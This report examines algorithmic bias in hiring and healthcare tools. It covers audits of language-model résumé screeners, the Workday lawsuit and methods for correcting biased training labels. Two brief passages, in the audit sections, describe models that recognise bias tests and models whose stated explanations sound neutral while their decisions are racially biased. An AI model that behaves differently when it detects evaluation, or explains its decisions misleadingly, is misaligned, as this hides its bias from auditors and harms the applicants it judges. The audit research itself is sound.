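A company doesn't have to wait for its recruiters to make exceptions. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two algorithms using 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of its interviews led to a hire.

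The first algorithm learned from past interviews and chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second used the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 10%. The first resembles hundreds of earlier interviewees, so the uncertainty is 1 percentage point and the score is about 12%. The second has an unusual background, so the uncertainty is 4 points and the score is about 18%. The algorithm ranks the second applicant higher because an interview would provide more information. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated both algorithms with the new results.

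The researchers trained the algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the algorithms' choices with the recruiters' on applications from January 2018 to April 2019.

| | Human recruiters | Learning from past interviews | Adding the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

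About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic and 34% were women. The ordinary algorithm selected more women than the recruiters did, but fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants. A model can evidently treat one group more favourably than people do and another less favourably, even when it learns from the same decisions.

Bias reversal didn't protect the Black and Hispanic applicants, perhaps partly because the recruiters weren't using information missing from the data. They saw little that the data didn't include, and the applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by the most lenient. The label was also the firm's own hiring decision, and Black and Hispanic people made up about 9% of those interviewed but under 5% of those hired. They may have been weaker candidates on average, or the interviewers may have been prejudiced.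 Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge that their measure of quality could be biased, and they had performance ratings for only a few employees.

This also limits what exploration can achieve. It can correct a mistaken belief about a group the firm has rarely interviewed. But if interviewers unfairly reject Black candidates, interviewing more of them gives the algorithm more rejections to learn from. The exploration bonus also shrinks as data accumulate, so the higher share of Black and Hispanic interviewees will last only if enough of them get hired.

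The firm never used either algorithm. The researchers estimated the 32% and 27% figures from interviewed applicants who resembled the ones the algorithms chose. They could update the algorithms only with applicants the firm had interviewed. The figures for race and sex are more certain because the firm had this information for nearly all applicants.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

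People who favour automated decisions often argue that even a biased algorithm is easier to inspect and repair than a biased person. Joe Collier discovered discrimination at St George's in a few minutes by entering the same applicant in two ways. He couldn't have done that with the selection panel, whose members would have remembered the first application. An investigator with access to an algorithm can repeat such a test thousands of times.

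Changing an algorithm can also have large and immediate effects. In the study by Li, Raymond and Bergman, adding one term to a formula raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected from 4% to 24%. The earlier research they reviewed is less encouraging about changing people. Exercises to reduce prejudice can work in the laboratory, but there is less evidence that they work in real organizations, and adding women to recruitment committees has sometimes hurt female applicants.

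Algorithms may even help people correct their own biases. In recruitment field experiments by Avery and colleagues, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see applicants' AI scores. The researchers calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than recruitment without AI. Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the labour market much better than human recruiters did. However, evaluators who defer to AI scores would also do so when the scores are biased.

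Inspecting an algorithm for bias can be difficult because companies often keep their algorithms secret, and even an investigator who can read the weights may misinterpret them. Suppose recruiters cut women's odds of an interview by half, while an algorithm cuts them by a quarter. The algorithm has a negative weight for women and discriminates against them, yet women would do better with it than with the recruiters. Cowgill reports that in the hiring experiment, the weight on a characteristic often had the opposite sign from the algorithm's effect on people with that characteristic. An investigator therefore needs to compare the algorithm's decisions with those of the people it would replace.

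Nor does finding a fault guarantee a repair, since removing one penalty, as Amazon did with the word "women's", may leave others in place.

The strongest reason for caution is that an algorithm applies the same mistake to everyone. *A survey of AI ethics in business literature* warns that biased systems look objective and can spread their biases quickly as more businesses adopt them. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one qualified applicant in 400. If they all use one algorithm with the same error rate, all five will reject the same 30%.

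This comparison exaggerates the difference, because human recruiters share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. But the concern is realistic. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a 2023 finding that 60% of Fortune 100 companies worked with one hiring-technology firm, HireVue. Those companies may use different models, so we can't tell from this figure how many of them make the same mistakes.

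An employer that replaces its recruiters with an algorithm also loses the exceptions they used to make, so it stops learning about applicants whom the algorithm never selects. It could avoid this by reserving some interviews for applicants with low scores, though more of them would probably fail.

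## How is inherited bias detected, and what do tests of current résumé screeners show?

An employer can't detect inherited prejudice by checking a model's accuracy, because that check compares the model with the decisions it learned from. In the example of the committee that accepted all 500 qualified men but only 60 of the 100 qualified women, a model that copies the committee's decisions is 100% accurate for both sexes. A fairer model that accepts all 100 qualified women differs from the committee's decisions on 40 women, so its measured accuracy is 100% for men but 80% for women. A developer who compared the two would choose the copy, and might even conclude that the fairer model was biased against women.

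Finding label bias therefore takes information that isn't in the labels. An investigator can compare how often a tool selects each group, change the signs of group membership in an application, or compare the tool's scores with later outcomes.

### Comparing selection rates

Under the four-fifths rule, a tool that recommends 40% of white applicants should recommend at least 32% of Black applicants. If it recommends only 20%, half the white rate, it fails. The investigator needs only to count applicants and recommendations, but has to decide which of them to count together, for example when a tool screens people for two kinds of job.

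| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% |
| Finance jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 100% |

The tool disadvantages white applicants for warehouse jobs and Black applicants for finance jobs, but it passes if the investigator combines the results across jobs.

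Researchers led by Stanford University found this problem in the records of Pymetrics, a company whose screening tool scores applicants on online games instead of résumés. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, the records cover 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that they found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. When they looked at each position separately, about one in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants and about one in 20 on Asian applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to such positions.

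A drawback of testing positions separately is that those with few applicants can fail by luck. If 80 white and 20 Black people apply for a job and each has a 50% chance of a recommendation, the Black applicants' rate will fall below four-fifths of the white applicants' rate about 19% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the Stanford result, though. The tenth of positions that failed received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If luck were the cause, they should have received less than a tenth, because luck mainly affects positions with few applicants.

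The rates also don't show why a tool favours a group. One of the researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the games might pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race, but she called this a guess and said they had no causal evidence. A tool can fail the four-fifths rule because one group has fewer qualified applicants. It can also pass while discriminating: if 60 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified and the tool selects 50 of each, the rates are equal, but at least ten qualified women are rejected.

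### Changing the name on an application

A name-swap audit avoids the problem of unequal qualifications by comparing two copies of an application that differ only in the name. Collier used this approach at St George's when he entered one applicant in two ways. Economists have long used it to test employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up applications to employers in Boston and Chicago in an experiment published in 2004. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

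Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked it to decide, one candidate at a time, who should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap is therefore

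$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

If only the name differs within a pair, the name must have caused any difference in the decisions, so the researchers didn't have to know whether any of these candidates deserved an interview.

But the test can detect only reactions to what the investigator changes. Suppose a developer removes names before training, and the model learns to penalize the word "women's". Swapping the name on a résumé leaves that word unchanged, so both copies get the same score and the model passes. A test that changed only names could have missed the penalties that Amazon's engineers found in their tool. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that language models' answers also depended on which signal of group membership the researchers used, so a result for names may not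 hold for other signals.

Changing several signals at once can detect more bias, but it makes it harder to tell what caused the difference. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". Five mostly older language models estimated each candidate's salary, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In both roles, all five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average.

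Part of that gap came from the descriptions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers changed the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Male names, titles and pronouns raised the estimate in three models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Whether the effect of the descriptions counts as bias depends on whether "technical lead" and "people manager" are two names for the same work or two different jobs.

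### Comparing scores with a later outcome

The healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs seemed fine as a predictor of costs. Its bias appeared only when researchers looked at how ill the patients were. An employer could similarly check whether men and women with the same score later perform equally well. If, among salespeople who scored 70, the women sell 10% more than the men, the model may be underrating women.

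Of the three tests, only this one compares the model with something close to the target. It requires a measure of performance that doesn't share the original prejudice, and employers usually have performance records only for people they hired.

Bias reversal can also make a fair model fail this test. If managers hold women to a higher standard in interviews, the women they hire will outperform men with the same scores, so the model will appear to underrate women. An employer can avoid this mistake by interviewing or hiring some applicants at random, as the company in Cowgill's experiment did with interviews.

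### Audits of language models

Outsiders rarely have an employer's performance records, but anyone can pay to send résumés to a commercial language model. Most public tests of these models therefore use name swaps or similar methods, and their results conflict.

An influential early audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found that white and male names had an advantage in tests of three embedding models. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, used the models to compare these with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared Black men's names with white men's, the white men's names had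 the advantage every time.

The result for race depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, which matches the difference in population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. So the models may have been reacting to unfamiliar names rather than to race. If so, a rare name would put both Black and white applicants at a disadvantage.

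A larger audit a year later, described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), found that women had an advantage. An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men with the same qualifications, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less.

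Even gaps this small can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, which about 35% of applicants did, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4. An investigator who ignored gender would miss nearly all of this, because Black applicants scored less than a tenth of a point below white applicants when averaged over both sexes.

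Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a simple screening task with an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated Black and white candidates, and men and women, almost equally. The researchers then kept that instruction but made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and a description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men.

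Some of these models also showed racial bias when the résumé gave no name but mentioned a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. When the models were asked to explain their decisions, their explanations sounded neutral, so an employer who read them to check for discrimination would probably miss the bias.

In the 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of 14 models that favoured white names, and the only one of the 13 tested for gender that significantly favoured men. The other models date from 2024 or later. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four had no significant racial gap. Ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but one model is weak evidence about the older generation.

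Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference in how five recent models treated applicants from different groups. They sent 40,726 requests to the models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In scenarios involving jobs, loans and emergency medical care, the models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the shares of Black and white applicants shortlisted for jobs differed by 0.2 percentage points.

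The order in which candidates were listed affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference. The first candidate on a list of four ended up 0.11 places higher on average. Order had a far stronger effect on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Fragile preferences*. When choosing between a man and a woman, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time but the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If an audit always listed the women second, this effect of order could look like sexism.

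### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from differences between models, because Gao and colleagues gave every model the same task and still found gaps in both directions. The same model can also favour different groups in different tests.

| Model | Task | Sex favoured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Women | VoxDev |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Decide whether to offer a phone interview | Men | Gao and colleagues |
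| GPT-4o-mini | Choose one of two candidates | Women | *Fragile preferences* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Estimate a salary | Men | Keita and colleagues |

GPT-4o-mini's two results could differ because choosing a candidate means judging who is better, while estimating a salary could mean predicting what employers pay. A model that has learned that men earn more may be predicting correctly, but an employer who used its estimate to decide what to offer would still pass the inequality on. The descriptions that Keita and colleagues changed along with the names may also have contributed to the difference.

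This explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since both tasks it was given ask whether a candidate is suitable. OpenAI released several versions under that name, so the researchers may have tested different ones. The résumés and the form of the answer also differed. The contradiction weakens the claim that old models favour men and new ones favour women, because the only old model in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured women in another audit.

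Some changes to the prompt can matter too. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details of a company's culture and a strict hiring standard created large gaps, while Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions had no effect. Their initial results seemed to show a large effect, with Black applicants rated lower under the new wording, but they had accidentally given the two groups different applications. The effect vanished once they compared matching applications.

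Models can also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The equal ranks don't necessarily mean the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Ties between otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats race. The ranking results come from lists in which the applications varied in quality, and without a hint, the models identified only about 2% of those lists as tests.

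Many of these gaps are so small that only a large audit can detect them. Qwen3.5-397B appears in both 2026 audits. Using 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 480 job applications per model, built from 12 profiles, which is probably too few to detect such a gap in one model. They found no significant difference, which is compatible with a small preference but much harder to reconcile with the 12-point gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. The newer models may be fairer, or the newer test may have lacked the details that triggered the bias.

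Small studies have the opposite problem, because a few of their many comparisons will look significant by chance. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested fast and slow versions of several AI products. In Microsoft's Copilot, gender had a significant effect for finance and fraud jobs in the fast version, while race had a significant effect for an HR job in the slow version. This could mean bias depends on the details of the product and the job, but each result comes from only about a hundred scores.

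An employer can't rely on one audit to choose the least biased model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. The tests generally detected bias but gave different rankings of which models were most biased. The rankings for age bias seemed to agree slightly until the researchers excluded uninformative tests by the same rule they had used for gender. The safest test uses the employer's own prompt, jobs and kind of résumé.

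### Hiring records, internet text or later training?

Amazon's tool learned from résumés sent to Amazon, but a general-purpose language model usually hasn't been trained on the hiring records of the employer that uses it. In that case, it can't have inherited that employer's prejudices, though it may have learned similar ones from internet text or later training.

The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested are the best evidence here for prejudice inherited from general text. Their developers had adapted them to compare documents, not to give users acceptable answers, and the models favoured white and male names. But the reversal with equally common names suggests that the models had learned which names are common at least as much as which people employers prefer.

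The preference for women and Black applicants in many later models is harder to explain as inherited from employers, since field experiments have repeatedly found that employers favour white applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that language models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suggest that later training intended to correct bias is the cause. An and colleagues likewise suspect that developers overcompensated. This would explain why models from different companies lean the same way, but not why most of the models in their audit marked down Black men.

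So far this is a hypothesis about finished models. A more direct test would be to give the same résumés to one model before and after the later training. If the preference for women appeared only afterwards, the training would be the likely cause.

Screening tools can still inherit bias from hiring records. An employer can train a language model further on the employer's own past decisions, or fit a scoring formula to an embedding model's output, as Isley and colleagues did with admissions scores. The finished tool can then learn the employer's prejudices, which a test of the original model would not reveal.

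### Do people correct biased recommendations?

Many employers use such tools only to advise people, so a recruiter should have the chance to reject a biased recommendation. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey finding that 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether this safeguard works. They recruited 528 Americans online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two white men and one man from the other group, or one white man and two from the other group. The table gives the results for well-paid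 jobs.

| The tool's recommendations | Participants who chose more white men |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white man and one other man | 49% |
| White men about 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only white men | 90% |
| White men about 26% of the time | 25% |
| Only the other men | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference without a biased tool, but when they used one, they followed its recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them. When the tool recommended only non-white men for well-paid jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white men than they were without a tool.

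The researchers simulated the recommendations, although they based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real embedding models. The design also made it easy to defer to the tool, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants lost nothing by following the recommendations and could use them to break the tie. Recruiters might resist more when the tool prefers someone clearly worse. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, though the tool never recommended him, so some of them can't have been reading carefully. The researchers excluded those trials. Busy recruiters may not read carefully either, but they have more at stake than people doing an online task.

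Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they chose. Their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs was about 13 percentage points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers examined it separately. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

The experiment supports the worry that a recruiter's review won't remove a tool's bias, at least when candidates are closely matched. But participants followed recommendations that favoured non-white men just as readily, so deferring to a tool could also reduce discrimination, as AI scores did in the experiments by Avery and colleagues.

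### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit against Workday concerns whether a company that sells screening software is responsible for the results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports his allegation that employers using Workday's platform turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his application. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools.

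On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin mostly refused Workday's request to throw out recent additions to the lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

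The ruling doesn't establish that Workday's software is biased. At this stage a judge decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that it did. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), an overview from 1 October, mentions no later ruling in the case.

Workday calls the claims false. It says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that it tests its products rigorously, and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. Software that ignores protected traits could still discriminate through proxies, which is the kind of discrimination alleged in the claim about employment gaps. And it matters less that the tools don't make the decisions if recruiters usually follow their recommendations. These objections aren't evidence that the software discriminates, but Workday's tests could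 settle much of the question if they compared selection rates job by job.

### Legal duties to test hiring tools

New York City has required employers since July 2023 to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Mills reports that state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city has since begun to issue fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Federal policy is moving the other way. In a June 2026 memorandum, the Justice Department argued that federal guidelines against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it, conflict with the civil rights law they are supposed to enforce. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that they would keep enforcing the doctrine. The European Union's AI Act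 classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which, as Gao and colleagues note, means they need a conformity assessment and continued monitoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

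## Can biased labels be corrected?

An audit can show that a model treats groups unequally, but someone then has to train a better one. If the old labels are biased, the developer can look for a label that more closely measures what the model is meant to predict, or try to repair the existing labels. The first option is safer when such a label exists. Repairing labels doesn't require new records, but each method relies on an assumption about how the labels went wrong.

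### Replacing cost with illness

The best evidence for changing the label comes from the American healthcare algorithm that measured patients' needs by their costs. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

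At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, although the algorithm didn't use race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients.

The researchers trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the label. None of the three used race.

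| Label | Black share of the 3% with the highest scores | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at the programme's purpose of finding ill ones.

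The paper also reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this figure comes from a simulation and measures the size of the disparity rather than the effect of a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

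Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training process.

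The new label, a count of illnesses, probably still understates Black patients' needs, though by less than cost does. A condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, and *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that diagnosis codes also reflect unequal access to care. Employers often have no comparable alternative label for the people they rejected, so they may have to work with the labels they have.

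### Giving some examples more weight

Kamiran and Calders, two computer scientists, proposed reweighting, which leaves every label unchanged but makes some examples count for more in training. For a person in group $s$ with label $c$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s, c)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. In the committee example, 500 of 1,000 men and 60 of 200 women have the label "accept", which is 46.7% of all 1,200 people. If labels were unrelated to sex, about 93 women would have been accepted instead of 60, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 93.3/60, or about 1.56.

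| | Number in the file | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 60 | 1.56 | 93.3 |
| Rejected women | 140 | 0.76 | 106.7 |
| Accepted men | 500 | 0.93 | 466.7 |
| Rejected men | 500 | 1.07 | 533.3 |

The weights give both groups a positive rate of 46.7%, but the correct rate is 50%, because half of the men and half of the women were qualified. The weights also lower the men's rate, although the committee had judged every man correctly.

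For a model that sees only the word "women's", this removes the penalty, taking the word's weight from −0.77 to zero. The same happens to the women's college and the verb "organized", without anyone having to identify them first. This is an advantage over deleting words one at a time, as Amazon's engineers did.

Reweighting achieves much less if the model's inputs also include whether each applicant is qualified. Every rejected woman gets the same weight, whether or not she was qualified, so the 40 qualified women the committee turned away still count as rejections. A qualified woman's predicted chance of acceptance rises from 60% to 75%, while a qualified man's stays at 100%. The model's weight on the word "women's" only shrinks from −2.87 to −2.40. A company that hired the 500 top-ranked applicants would still hire only men.

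Ionescu and colleagues tested what reweighting does when the labels are accurate. They ran 3,000 simulations of a condition that affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that change came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and parity would have thought reweighting was harmless.

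The minority bears most of the cost because of how the weights work. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, they shift each group's log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \ln\frac{P(Y=1 \mid g)}{P(Y=0 \mid g)}$$

where $Y$ is the label and $g$ the group. This moves every group towards the overall rate, which is always closest to the rate of the largest group. In the committee example, women gain 0.71 and men lose 0.13. That helps the women because their recorded rate was too low. In the simulation, the minority's higher rate was correct, so the shift hid real cases.

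Real records often don't show which situation applies. Women from ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so their records may contain too few cases. If so, reweighting could raise their predicted risk towards the truth. If instead their true rate is higher and the records are accurate, reweighting would lower their predicted risk and cause doctors to miss more cases. Ionescu and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the true rates differ.

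A developer can also search for better weights instead of calculating them from the formula. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) tries this and concludes that how well it works depends on the fairness measure used. Finding weights that satisfy a measure doesn't show that the measure suits the data.

### Working backwards from the prejudice

Jiang and Nachum derive their weights from their account of prejudice as a fixed penalty, in which people label as accurately as a given amount of bias allows. Let $y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that someone with features $x$ deserves the label $y$, and $y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$ the probability of receiving it. The biased function is the $\hat{y}$ that minimizes

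$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{y}(x)\,\|\,y_{\text{true}}(x)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \hat{y}(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)\Big] = \epsilon$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The function $c$ expresses a fairness condition, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of bias, which is zero when there is none. For demographic parity, the second expression is the women's selection rate minus the overall rate.

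To solve this, we introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative to zero. For each person, $\ln(\hat{y}/y_{\text{true}}) + \lambda c(x,y)$ must then be the same for both labels. It follows that

$$y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)}$$

and, turning this around,

$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$$

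The developer uses the exponential to calculate each example's weight. Jiang and Nachum's main result is a proof that training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model approaches the truth as the data grow, but the guarantee is weak. With ten features, halving the guaranteed error could take about 17 million times as much data, though the guarantee improves if the features follow a simpler pattern.

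Since nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, a loop finds it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far its predictions violate the fairness condition.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the women's selection rate is below the overall rate, or lower it if the women's rate is above.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and return to step 2.

An accepted woman's weight is $e^{\lambda}/(1+e^{\lambda})$, a rejected woman's is $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, and every man's is one half. If sex is the only input to the model in the committee example, the loop settles at $\lambda = 0.85$, which exactly cancels the −0.85 penalty for being a woman that ordinary training produces. Accepted women then have a weight of 0.70 and rejected women 0.30, and the women's rate rises to 50%, the true rate. Kamiran and Calders's weights missed this rate because they also changed the men's rate.

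The method suits the committee less well if the résumés show who is qualified. The prejudice Jiang and Nachum describe mainly affects borderline candidates, but the committee rejected 40% of the women who certainly deserved acceptance.

Jiang and Nachum compared their method with ordinary training, with adjusting a finished model's outputs, and with penalizing unfairness during training. Across five datasets and four fairness conditions, their method came closest to satisfying the condition in 15 of the 20 comparisons. In the Adult census data, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. In data on crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates measure how often the models disagreed with the recorded labels, so we can't tell from them whether the models moved closer to the truth.

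The correct labels were known in only one experiment. The researchers took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training on these labels gave 88% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Their method reached 96%, close to the 98% achieved by training on correct labels. But they had given the method the true proportion of 2s, 10%.

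An employer doesn't know the equivalent figure for qualified women. The method supplies it by assuming that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness condition. For demographic parity, the assumption is that men and women deserve acceptance at equal rates. If only 30% of the women had been qualified, the loop would still have raised their acceptance rate to 50%.

### Recovering the best rule with a fairness constraint

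Biased labels can make a model reject all women, but Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can prevent this. The developer considers only models that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased labels, then picks the one that makes the fewest errors on those labels. Equal opportunity here means that, among people the committee accepted, the model must accept the same share of women as of men.

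A model that rejects every woman accepts none of the women the committee accepted. To satisfy the constraint, it would have to reject all the men too, which would contradict many of the men's labels. The rule that would be best with unbiased labels satisfies the constraint without contradicting so many of the men's labels. In the paper's model of prejudice, every deserving woman has the same chance of a wrong label, so the women the committee accepted are a representative sample of the deserving ones.

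As before, let $n$ be the ordinary noise and $v$ the share of deserving women who get negative labels, and let $r$ be women's share of the data. If wrong labels are the only problem, the constraint recovers the best rule when

$$(1-r)(1-2n) + r\big[(1-n)(1-2v) - n\big] > 0$$

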